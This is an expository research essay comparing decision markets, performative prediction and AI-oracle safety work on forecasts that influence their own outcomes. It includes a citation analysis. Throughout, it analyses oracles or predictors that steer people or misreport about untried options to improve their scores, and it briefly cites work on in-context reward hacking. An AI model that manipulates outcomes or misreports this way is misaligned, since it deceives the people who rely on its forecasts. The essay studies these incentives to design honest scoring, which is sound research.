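Suppose a bank forecasts a 40% chance of default for two similar borrowers, and this is correct. If both default, the penalty is 0.36. If neither does, it is 0.16. If only one does, the penalty is −0.24, which is a reward. These average out to exactly zero. With n cases and an observed default rate m, the general formula is

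(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance differences between the observed and true rates. Boeken and colleagues also give a version for continuous quantities.

This changes the bank's incentives in the earlier example, where the Brier score favoured a forecast of 0 over the correct forecast of 0.4. When only the error counts, the expected penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and zero for a forecast of 0.4, so the correct forecast is best. The bank doesn't need conditional forecasts, because the method works whenever a correct forecast exists.

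When several forecasts would be correct, the method gives them all the same expected score, so the newspaper would do equally well by announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run. A forecaster also gains nothing by lying about an untried option, but isn't penalised for it. If B is chosen, a forecaster who understated A but was right about B has no error, and neither does an honest one. Honesty about every option is strictly best only if each has some chance of being taken.

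The method needs repeated observations, which limits where it can be used. A lender can compare many similar borrowers, but a forecaster of one election or one epidemic has only one outcome. With conditional forecasts, each response that occurs must occur at least twice. Boeken and colleagues' theorem holds however noisy the estimate is, but a real forecaster might dislike being paid largely by chance. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, which divides by the probability that a response is chosen, this one doesn't require anyone to know that probability.

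### Retraining on conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues also apply conditional forecasts to retraining. They prove that a single round of retraining produces a correct model if the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast once the response is known, and if every response has some chance of occurring whatever the forecast. Such a model is both performatively stable and performatively optimal.

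In the lending example, the forecast affects defaults through the interest rate. The bank can predict the chance of default at each rate it might charge, instead of predicting whether a borrower will default. If the forecast has no other effect on defaults, deploying a new model doesn't change these chances. With data on borrowers at every rate, the bank can then learn them all in one round, whereas its single forecast took many rounds to approach 40%. But if the bank always charges the rate its model recommends, it may have no data on the other rates, and retraining then won't correct wrong forecasts for them.

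The theorem also assumes that the bank's family of models includes the correct one, and it ignores sampling error. In the theorem, the optimal model is the one with the smallest error, whereas Perdomo and colleagues' definition of performative risk allows any loss function. If the loss is the Brier score, the bank could still lower its loss by charging rates at which defaults are easier to predict. With correct conditional forecasts, the bank would know how many borrowers to expect to default at each rate, but it would still have to choose a rate.

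## Which results are the same and which only look alike

Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining can produce a performatively optimal model, by which they mean a model whose forecasts are correct. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, a performatively optimal model may give incorrect forecasts because those forecasts make people easier to predict. Elsewhere, the communities use different names for the same idea, and the table lists the nearest equivalents.

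| | Decision markets | Performative prediction | AI oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Expert or trader | Firm that deploys a model | Oracle or predictor |
| Reaction | Decision rule | Distribution map | Effect of the answer on its readers |
| Honest answer | True chance of success for each option | Performatively stable model | Fixed point, or the chance if nobody reads the answer |
| Manipulated answer | Report that gets a more profitable option chosen | Performatively optimal model | Answer chosen for its effect on the world |
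| Repair | Success bonus, random choice or a share of the result | Retraining, or learning the distribution map | Erased answers, a short list of answers, or training that ignores influence |

Most machine-learning researchers wouldn't call the performatively optimal model manipulated. The oracle column has two defensible answers because researchers disagree about the question. In the simulation of the erasure design, one company would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, but the forecast that would come true once published was 10.5.

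### Stable forecasts and fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for a single forecast, "performatively stable" and "fixed point" mean the same thing if the forecaster can report any probability and the scoring rule is strictly proper.

Perdomo and colleagues' definition of stability allows any loss, but the match fails for some losses. Suppose the bank's loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. The best report is then 0 whenever the chance of default is below 50%. If publishing a forecast p makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.5p, a bank that publishes 0 sees 20% of its borrowers default, retrains, and publishes 0 again, so its forecast is stable even though it is wrong.

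The match also fails when the family of models is too limited. Suppose that when the bank forecasts p, half the borrowers default with probability 0.1 + 0.5p and the other half with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The bank's records distinguish the two groups, but it can only use models that give every borrower the same forecast. With the Brier score, the stable forecast is 40%. That equals the overall default rate, but 30% of the first group and 50% of the second default, so the forecast is wrong for both.

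Machine learning also has a theorem closely related to the 1954 existence theorem. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters are bounded, and the data change gradually with the model. Unlike their retraining theorem, this result holds however strongly the data react to the model, as long as the reaction has some limit.

They also give an example with no stable model, which is nearly identical to the epidemic example. The outcome is certain to be 0 if the forecast is at least 50% and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Boeken and colleagues' version differs only when the forecast is exactly 50%.

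### Two limits on the same distance

Perdomo et al. and Oesterheld et al. both limit how far the best-scoring answer can be from the stable one, but neither limit is always tighter. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, Perdomo et al.'s limit becomes s and Oesterheld et al.'s becomes s/(2(1 − s)), where s is the steepest slope of the reaction function.

| Steepest slope | Perdomo and colleagues' limit | Oesterheld and colleagues' limit |
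|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 16.2 |

The later result gives a tighter limit when reactions are weak, and the earlier one does when they are strong. Two probabilities can't be more than 1 apart, so a limit above 1 rules nothing out. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.97, the best report was 0 and the fixed point was 0.8, so the actual distance was 0.8.

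The limits differ because the proofs work differently. Perdomo and colleagues show that moving a distance d away from the stable model raises the loss on the current data by at least γd²/2, while the resulting shift in the data can lower it by at most Lεd. The move can therefore lower the total loss only if d is at most 2Lε/γ. Oesterheld and colleagues first bound the error of the best report and then multiply that bound by 1/(1 − s), which becomes very large as s approaches 1.

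Perdomo and colleagues measure a change in the data by earth mover's distance, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues use the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. The choice hardly matters for yes-or-no events, but it can matter when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a television network scores a small, middling or large audience as 0, 0.5 or 1. By earth mover's distance, going from a 100% chance of a small audience to a 100% chance of a large one is twice as big a change as going to a 100% chance of a middling one. The straight-line distance is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

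The constants also differ. Perdomo and colleagues combine the fastest change in the loss anywhere with its weakest curvature anywhere. Under the logarithmic score, the loss changes arbitrarily fast near 0 and 1, so their theorem gives no finite bound. Oesterheld and colleagues use the slope and curvature at the report, which keeps the bound finite. This is also why they could shrink it with exponential scoring rules.

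Perdomo and colleagues can also shrink their limit by adding a penalty for large parameters. Adding such a penalty to a scoring rule would defeat the rule's purpose. If the square of the reported probability were added to the Brier penalty, a forecaster who believed that the chance of rain was 40% would do best to report 20%.

### Small traders and weak firms

Oesterheld and colleagues describe their result about small traders as analogous to one by Hardt and colleagues about firms with little performative power. In both results, a participant with little influence does almost as well as possible by taking the current situation as given, but participants who act together regain the influence of a single large one.

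The firm result gives a much looser limit when applied to the same market. With 100 equal traders, the Brier score and a reaction function with a slope of 0.5, each trader can move the event's probability by at most half a percentage point. Hardt and colleagues' theorem limits the squared error of each trader's forecast to 0.005, which allows an error of about seven percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem allows only a quarter of a point. With 400 traders, the two limits are about 3.5 and 0.06 points.

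The looser theorem doesn't require a smooth reaction, though, so it also covers a small trader who can tip a decision between two options. Performative power includes this influence, which would look small if judged by the trader's share of the capital.

Competition also works differently in the two settings. Two firms that offer identical services can have no performative power in equilibrium, because customers can leave. Two equal traders still hold half the capital each, so the limit on their errors is half that for a lone expert. Readers of a market price see only the average, so they can't switch to another trader's forecast.

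### What the manipulations have in common

For every proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is the sum of an error term and an uncertainty term, which Boeken and colleagues call *divergence* and *entropy*. Under the logarithmic score, the uncertainty term is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The uncertainty term with its sign reversed is the function called h in the theory of decision markets and G in the theory of scoring rules. Three of the earlier manipulations therefore have the same source of profit, measured here in Brier score.

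| Manipulation | Saving in uncertainty | Added error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank forecasts 0% instead of 40% | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Expert understates A so that the decision maker takes B | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Newspaper announces a 100% chance of a run instead of 90% | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.036 |

The algebra is the same, but the opportunities to gain by misreporting differ. The expert isn't penalized for the lie because nobody tests it, but can only choose between existing chances, and a small lie achieves nothing unless it changes which option comes out on top. The bank and the newspaper are penalized for their errors, but they can change the chance itself, and even a slight misreport usually brings some gain.

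Firms also steer people for reasons other than to reduce uncertainty. Hardt and colleagues describe a video platform that could reward creators for making consistent videos, so that their popularity is easier to predict. It could also recommend addictive videos to increase viewing. Removing the uncertainty term from the platform's score would take away its incentive to reward consistency but not its incentive to recommend addictive videos.

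All three lines of research use randomness to separate a forecast's influence from its evaluation. In decision markets, the decision maker chooses an option at random and divides the scores by the probability of that choice, so that influence over the choice doesn't change expected pay. Oracle designers erase some answers at random before anyone reads them and reward only those. Machine-learning researchers randomise the predictions people receive, which, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, can separate the effect of a prediction from the characteristics that would normally have led to it. Random predictions help researchers learn how outcomes depend on the forecast, but erased answers show only what happens when nobody reads one.

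### Who knows the reaction, and who can change it

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows the reaction function and the client doesn't, which is a problem for the client because the expert can use this knowledge. In most work on performative prediction, one firm is both forecaster and client, and its problem is that it doesn't know how people will react. If a bank runs experiments to find out, it gains the knowledge that AI safety researchers worry about an oracle having.

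Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that makes such experiments more efficient. After deploying a model, a firm can calculate how any other model would perform on the resulting data. If the firm also knows a limit on how strongly people react, it can rule out some models without deploying them.

Suppose the bank forecasts a 40% chance of default and has an expected loss of 0.24. On its current data, a forecast of 100% would have a loss of 0.60. If borrowers' chance of default moves at most half as far as the forecast does, the shift in the data could lower that loss only to 0.30. This is still above 0.24, so the bank can reject that forecast without trying it. A forecast of 0% would have a loss of 0.40 on the current data, which the shift could lower to 0.20, so the bank would have to try it.

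In a decision market, the decision maker chooses and knows the reaction to the forecasts but doesn't know each option's chance of success, so randomising is a possible fix. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that in their setting, randomising would mean changing the reaction function itself. A newspaper, for example, can't make its readers decide at random whether to withdraw their savings. Even when a decision maker can randomise, it may be impractical. Hudson notes that when a developer trains an AI system this way, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

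This difference also explains why some theorems only seem to conflict. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule works under every decision rule, whereas Hudson found a payment that works under a decision rule chosen to suit that payment. Hudson also uses several forecasters, which the impossibility theorem doesn't cover. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result for symmetric rules applies to a decision maker who always takes the best-looking option, and an asymmetric success bonus avoids it. Oesterheld and colleagues' impossibility result covers every strictly proper rule, symmetric or not, because they let the reaction function vary.

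Their limits on the forecaster's error don't carry over to the max rule either, because they require a smooth reaction at the best report.

### One forecast or millions

The economists of 1954 and Oesterheld and colleagues study a single forecast. A bank's model makes one for each borrower, and it can change the borrowers' recorded characteristics even without changing the outcome. In the credit simulations by Perdomo and colleagues, borrowers changed their records to look safer, but this never affected whether they defaulted.

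Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have many credit lines and a 30% chance of default, while the other half have few lines and a 10% chance. The bank charges borrowers with many lines more, so they close lines until they have few too. The default rate among people with few lines is now 20%, and the bank's old forecast of 10% for them is wrong. Each borrower's chance of default is the same as before, so the forecast was neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating, but the bank can no longer use the number of credit lines to tell the two groups apart.

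The distribution map can describe this problem because it includes borrowers' characteristics, whereas the reaction function f relates a forecast only to the outcome. A bank that anticipated the change might give less weight to credit lines, which would leave borrowers less reason to close them. Taking its own influence into account would improve the bank's model without requiring the bank to misstate anyone's risk.

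### Accuracy or benefit

Researchers on decision markets mainly want the decision maker to choose well, so Othman and Sandholm could accept a payment rule that leaves the expert free to misreport forecasts about the rejected options. AI safety researchers usually want the forecasts to be true, partly because people may use them for decisions that nobody had in mind when designing the reward.

Boeken and colleagues separate the two aims, which they think earlier work had merged. They call a score *proper* if a correct forecast maximises it and *incentive compatible* if the reports that are best for the forecaster are also best for the decision maker. Chen and colleagues had instead used "incentive compatible" to mean strictly proper. The expert who understates A is correct about the option taken but harms the decision maker. An expert who receives a share of the result recommends the better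 option but needn't forecast its chance of success correctly.

In performative prediction, whether the performatively optimal model is accurate or beneficial depends on the loss that the firm chooses.

Hudson gives two reasons for not just rewarding an AI system according to how much people benefit. People find it hard to specify their preferences over every possible outcome, and the outcome may change those preferences or people's ability to report them honestly. For example, if users rated the results of an oracle's advice, the oracle could increase its reward by changing what satisfied them.

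### Optimal as a goal and as a failure

Perdomo and colleagues treat the performatively optimal model as the one an institution should ideally deploy, and they find stable models attractive partly because such models can come close to it. Oesterheld and colleagues took the term "performatively optimal" from them and kept its definition, but in their work the performatively optimal forecast is what a dishonest expert reports, and the stable forecast is the honest one.

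Perdomo and colleagues' first example, a biased coin, can be read as a problem of minimizing error or of reporting true chances. A model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups. With one choice of their constants, the true chance in the first group is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast's value, so a forecast of 75% matches the true chance. The second group mirrors the first, so the matching forecast is 25%. These stable forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.1875. The forecasts that minimize this error are about 83% and 17%, which produce true chances of about 77% and 23% and an expected squared error of 0.1833. A firm that wants the lowest expected squared error should switch to these optimal forecasts, but a client who wants to know the true chances should keep the stable ones, because the optimal forecasts are wrong by nearly seven percentage points.

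We can also describe the difference by who moves first. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which one player chooses the forecast and the other chooses the probability that results from it. If both move at once, the forecaster takes the other player's move as given, and the game can settle only at a fixed point. If the forecaster moves first and foresees the response, the best move is the performatively optimal forecast. Economists call this outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, and Perdomo and colleagues use that term for the solution a bank should want when borrowers adapt to its model.

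Later machine-learning researchers are more wary of this goal. Hardt and colleagues treat a firm's ability to gain from steering as a sign of power that competition authorities might want to examine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under the usual assumption that borrowers are perfectly rational, performatively optimal rules can place an especially heavy burden on the people subject to them.

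Boeken and colleagues' method of scoring only the error removes the conflict when a correct forecast exists. If none exists, there may still be an optimal forecast. In the epidemic example, where policy makers act only on forecasts above 50%, only a forecast of exactly 50% gets the best Brier score. Policy makers then do nothing, and a large epidemic is certain.

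## Who cites whom, and which ideas did not cross

Seven of the papers compared above appeared in 2023 or later, so their authors could have cited all three communities and the economists of 1954. The table shows which groups they did cite. A group counts as cited if the authors mention at least one of these early works:

- **1954 papers:** Grunberg and Modigliani's article or Simon's.
- **Decision markets:** any of the papers by Othman and Sandholm, Chen and Kash, or Chen and colleagues from 2010 to 2014.
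- **Performative prediction:** the 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.
- **AI oracles:** the 2012 article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, or Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper.

The last column covers the 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, which joined the three lines. Blank cells are unchecked.

| Paper | 1954 papers | Decision markets | Performative prediction | AI oracles | Oesterheld et al. (2023) |
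|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hudson, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perdomo, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boeken and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heitzig, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | | | Yes | Yes | |

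Every paper cites performative prediction, but none of the six with complete rows cites all four early groups. Four of the six miss only one group. Oesterheld and colleagues leave out the economists, as does Hudson. Boeken and colleagues leave out the oracle papers, and Heitzig leaves out decision markets.

The table covers only a few selected papers. It omits the founding papers, so it can't show whether Perdomo and colleagues knew about decision markets in 2020, or whether Othman and Sandholm knew the 1954 theorem. It also leaves out recent work on decision markets, such as Brown and McCormick's *Carroll Mechanisms*. Some citations may be missing because authors often cut references to fit a page limit. Hudson's row describes the preprint, which may differ from the conference version.

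Hardt and Mendler-Dünner first released their survey in 2023, but the current version cites work from late 2024, so they could have included Chan's 2022 paper and the one by Oesterheld and colleagues. They could hardly have included Hudson's preprint, which is dated 31 December 2024.

### Different histories of one problem

Researchers disagree about where the subject began. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey starts with Morgenstern in 1928. Hudson writes that concern about oracles' predictions affecting outcomes began with Armstrong and O'Rorke in 2017, and that Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper then formulated it more rigorously. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner co-wrote that 2020 paper, but their survey doesn't mention oracles.

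Oesterheld and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem to show that a continuous reaction function has a fixed point, as the economists did in 1954. They illustrate it with a bank run, as Merton did, but cite neither the economists nor Merton. The omission didn't affect their results, since the argument takes one line once Brouwer's theorem is known, but it meant the paper didn't direct readers to the earlier debate about whether a forecaster could find such a point.

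The old economists seem to be cited together. The papers by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, by Perdomo, and by Heitzig all cite Morgenstern, Merton, Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani. Heitzig also cites the other two papers, so he may well have found the economists there. Perdomo read the original papers and modelled his title on Grunberg and Modigliani's. He reports that Simon learned of the problem from a 1944 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek.

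### How the crossings happened

Some ideas crossed because a researcher changed subject. Caspar Oesterheld wrote about decision markets with Vincent Conitzer in 2020, three years before the paper on performative forecasts. Conitzer had already written a paper with Peng Shi and Mingyu Guo in 2009 on how to reward forecasters who might act to make their own predictions come true.

The same group learned of performative prediction through a tip. In the acknowledgements of their 2023 paper, Oesterheld and colleagues thank Alexander Pan and Bastian Stern for pointing them to related literature, and forum posts about the work credit Pan with the pointer to performative prediction. The group also thanks Meena Jagadeesan, who had co-written *Performative Power* and other work in that field. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson did most of their work on the paper in SERI MATS, a training programme for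 AI safety researchers.

Some work also crossed in the other direction. Pan and Jagadeesan later co-wrote *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), a paper on language models whose outputs change the world they respond to. In AI safety, "reward hacking" means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite this paper, so they were not ignoring AI safety as a whole.

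Boeken and colleagues came from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. They had already studied how decision-support systems change the data used to evaluate them, and they cite medical researchers who worry that an accurate prognosis can harm patients by fulfilling itself. In their acknowledgements they name two experts on scoring rules, Jason Hartline and Tilmann Gneiting, who may have led them to the decision-market papers, though they don't say so there.

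The idea of using conditional forecasts crossed between the literatures with full credit. Hudson observed that if people react to a forecast only by choosing an action, forecasts conditional on that action are no longer performative. Boeken and colleagues quote this remark and generalise it with their causal graphs.

Machine-learning researchers went looking for the economists' work and brought it back to attention. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that economic theory "was lost on" their field, and their survey helps to close that gap. They list other work they left out, including the philosophical literature on what Roger Buck called "reflexive predictions" in 1963, but they don't mention decision markets or oracles among these omissions. Either they didn't know the work on those two topics or they didn't think of it as part of the subject.

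### Ideas that crossed late or only in part

**Random choice with reweighted scores.** Chen and colleagues' remedy for dishonest advice was to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. The idea had reached AI safety by 2023, when Oesterheld and colleagues mentioned it, and by 2025 it had reached causal inference, which already used such divisors under the name "inverse probability weights". Boeken and colleagues prove that the weighted scores work for conditional forecasts in general, as long as every response has some chance of occurring. They add that a client who doesn't know the probabilities would need an unbiased estimate of the weights, and it is unclear whether one exists.

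Neither Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, nor Perdomo, nor Heitzig mentions the remedy. The omission matters most for Heitzig, who leaves open how his oracle could learn people's reactions to announcements it never makes.

Chen and colleagues' remedy would only partly help Heitzig. His predictor doesn't choose the announcement and has no reason to lie, so he would need the random choice but not the weights. But if the oracle announces intervals with endpoints in whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, and giving each even a 0.01% chance would make more than half of all announcements random. In practice the predictor would have to learn from a small sample of intervals and guess the reactions to the rest.

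**Misreporting about untried options.** In Othman and Sandholm's central example, an expert says an option is bad so that nobody will try it and test the claim. Some AI safety researchers now know the example, as do Boeken and colleagues, who retell it with traffic. A forecaster finds jams on Route A hard to predict and falsely announces a terrible one. All the drivers take Route B, which is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear.

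The example doesn't appear in the machine-learning survey or in Perdomo's paper. But Perdomo compares his results with *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2023), a paper he wrote with Michael Kim about a very similar setting. In that setting, a person's outcome depends on their characteristics and on a decision from a fixed list, just as success in a decision market depends on the option taken. The learner doesn't try to mislead anyone, so nothing corresponds to the expert's lie, but data about rejected decisions is still missing.

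Hudson and Oesterheld and colleagues both cite the 2022 paper that introduced **performative power**, a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues liken their result about small traders to the paper's result about competing firms. Hudson lists the paper among others that are largely about stability, accuracy and training methods. Neither applies the measure to an oracle.

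Measuring an oracle's power could be useful there, because its owners would know how much any answer could change the outcome before they decided whether to ask the question. Suppose again that the bank has a 70% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. Depending on the forecast it prints, the newspaper can lower that chance to about 8% or raise it to about 95%. Its power over the outcome is the larger of these two changes, about 62 percentage points. The scaffold that Bengio and colleagues propose makes a related comparison, but for one answer at a time and only for a specified harm. The owners would need experiments to estimate the oracle's power, and these would be hard to carry out for an event as rare as a bank run.

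The **convergence of retraining** is an idea that crossed between fields fairly easily. Oesterheld and colleagues adapted it to forecasts, and Boeken and colleagues showed when a single round of retraining is enough. Heitzig describes retraining for a single forecast in different terms. He imagines somebody who asks an oracle for a probability, acts on it, and repeats this until the answer stops changing.

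Heitzig cites the 2020 paper for the idea of a stable forecast but not for its convergence theorem. He didn't need the theorem because he assumes that the reaction function never decreases, which guarantees convergence even where the function is steep. In his start-up example, the function has slopes of about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79 at the fixed points of 10%, 80% and 90%, so only the 80% point is unstable.

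**Choosing among fixed points as agency.** In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues suggested that a system might be safer if it didn't choose its fixed point to serve a goal. Heitzig later raised this worry without citing them, so this citation gap is within AI safety.

Machine learning researchers rarely discuss which stable forecast a forecaster would choose. The main retraining theorem applies only when people react to the model weakly enough that just one stable model exists, so there is no choice to make. Perdomo warns that a forecaster can end up at a poor equilibrium, but he treats this as a performance failure rather than a sign that the forecaster has preferences.

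### Papers cited for something else

A paper marked "yes" in the table can still leave out important ideas from the work it cites. Perdomo cites Oesterheld and colleagues once, in a list of papers about finding stable points, although their main theorem is that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will usually avoid stable points. This bears on Perdomo's conclusion that a good forecaster should steer. In his example supporting that conclusion, the best-scoring forecasts are 0 and 100%, and each is wrong by one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem implies that steering for a better score normally involves some error of this kind, a consequence Perdomo doesn't discuss.

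Boeken and colleagues cite the same paper for its treatment of when correct forecasts exist. In the same paragraph they write that, to their knowledge, "the only existing work on scoring rules for performative forecasts" concerns decision makers who choose between options. This overlooks Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and the rest of the paper they have just cited, which studies scoring rules for forecasts that affect an event in any way. Their impossibility theorem is still new because, unlike the earlier results, it covers conditional forecasts.

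Two lines of work are cited even less. Oesterheld and colleagues, Hudson, and Heitzig cite Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments, in which learning programs changed their own data to make it easier to predict, but the two machine-learning papers and Boeken and colleagues don't. Philosophers have studied a version of the problem under the name *epistemic decision theory*, which asks what a rational person should believe when the belief affects whether it is true. Of the six papers with complete rows, only the one by Oesterheld and colleagues cites this work. It discusses a 2013 article by Hilary Greaves that includes examples of people knowingly adopting false beliefs. Those examples require beliefs about several propositions at once, but Oesterheld and colleagues found that a single yes-or-no forecast is enough.

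### Why the gaps exist

Nobody has asked the authors, so any explanation is an inference from what they wrote.

Differences in vocabulary may explain the missing citations. An economist who searches for "decision markets" won't find papers on "distribution shift", and neither term leads to papers on "oracles". The references offer some support for this explanation. Oesterheld and colleagues, Hudson, and Boeken and colleagues all cite Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 article, the standard modern reference on proper scoring rules. Of the six, only they cite work on decision markets. People who learn the theory of scoring rules apparently have a good chance of finding the decision-market papers, unlike people who learn about calibration or retraining.

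But shared words do not always lead to citations. Krueger and colleagues put "distributional shift" in their title, which is almost the machine-learning term for the symptom. In 2014 Masaaki Oka and colleagues published *Predicting Own Action: Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Induced by Proper Scoring Rules*. A search for "self-fulfilling prophecy" or "proper scoring rules" would find it, but only Oesterheld and colleagues cite it. Heitzig produced his text with help from an AI assistant, Claude Opus 5, and still missed the decision-market papers, though he doesn't say whether he used it to search for related work.

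Different publication venues do not fully explain the lack of citations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an article on strategic behaviour from the *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*, the journal that published Chen and colleagues' main article in 2014. They also cite a performative-prediction paper from the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. They cite Yiling Chen too, but for a paper on fairness in the labour market.

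The papers' purposes probably best explain whom they cite. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo, and Heitzig all ask whether a self-consistent answer exists and how to find it, as the 1954 papers did, and all cite those papers. Oesterheld and colleagues and Hudson ask how to reward a forecaster who might lie, the question asked in 2010, and they cite the decision-market papers. Boeken and colleagues ask both questions and cite both groups. The pattern holds for all six papers, but that is a small sample, and the pattern was noticed after the fact. This explanation also can't be separated from the one based on vocabulary, because anyone who wants to reward an honest forecaster will learn the vocabulary of scoring rules.

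If the omissions reflect different purposes, some of them may be justified. A bank that trains its own model doesn't have to pay an expert, and nobody in the bank gains by deceiving it, so Chen and colleagues' theorems about payments address a problem that the bank doesn't have. The bank can also learn about untried options in other ways, such as the methods for bandit problems that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw on. In the other direction, a newspaper can't randomise its readers' reactions, so Oesterheld and colleagues had good reason to mention random choice only briefly.

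This defence assumes that a firm's model has no interest of its own in the outcome. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to steer people although nobody designed it to:

- The model searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it has learned to.
- Something other than ordinary training selects among models by their results, such as population-based training or competition between firms.
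- The model learns only from historical data, which it couldn't influence, and generalises badly once it can.
- Developers build powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on small adjustments to the parameters.

The second route does not require advanced AI. If a bank tries several lending models on real borrowers and keeps the one whose predictions turn out best, it may select a model that made its borrowers easier to predict. The bank would then have the problem that Othman and Sandholm described, with the model in place of the expert, even though no one at the bank meant to deceive anyone. If the model also recommends what to do with each borrower, its errors about the rejected options will not be penalized, just as the expert's were not.
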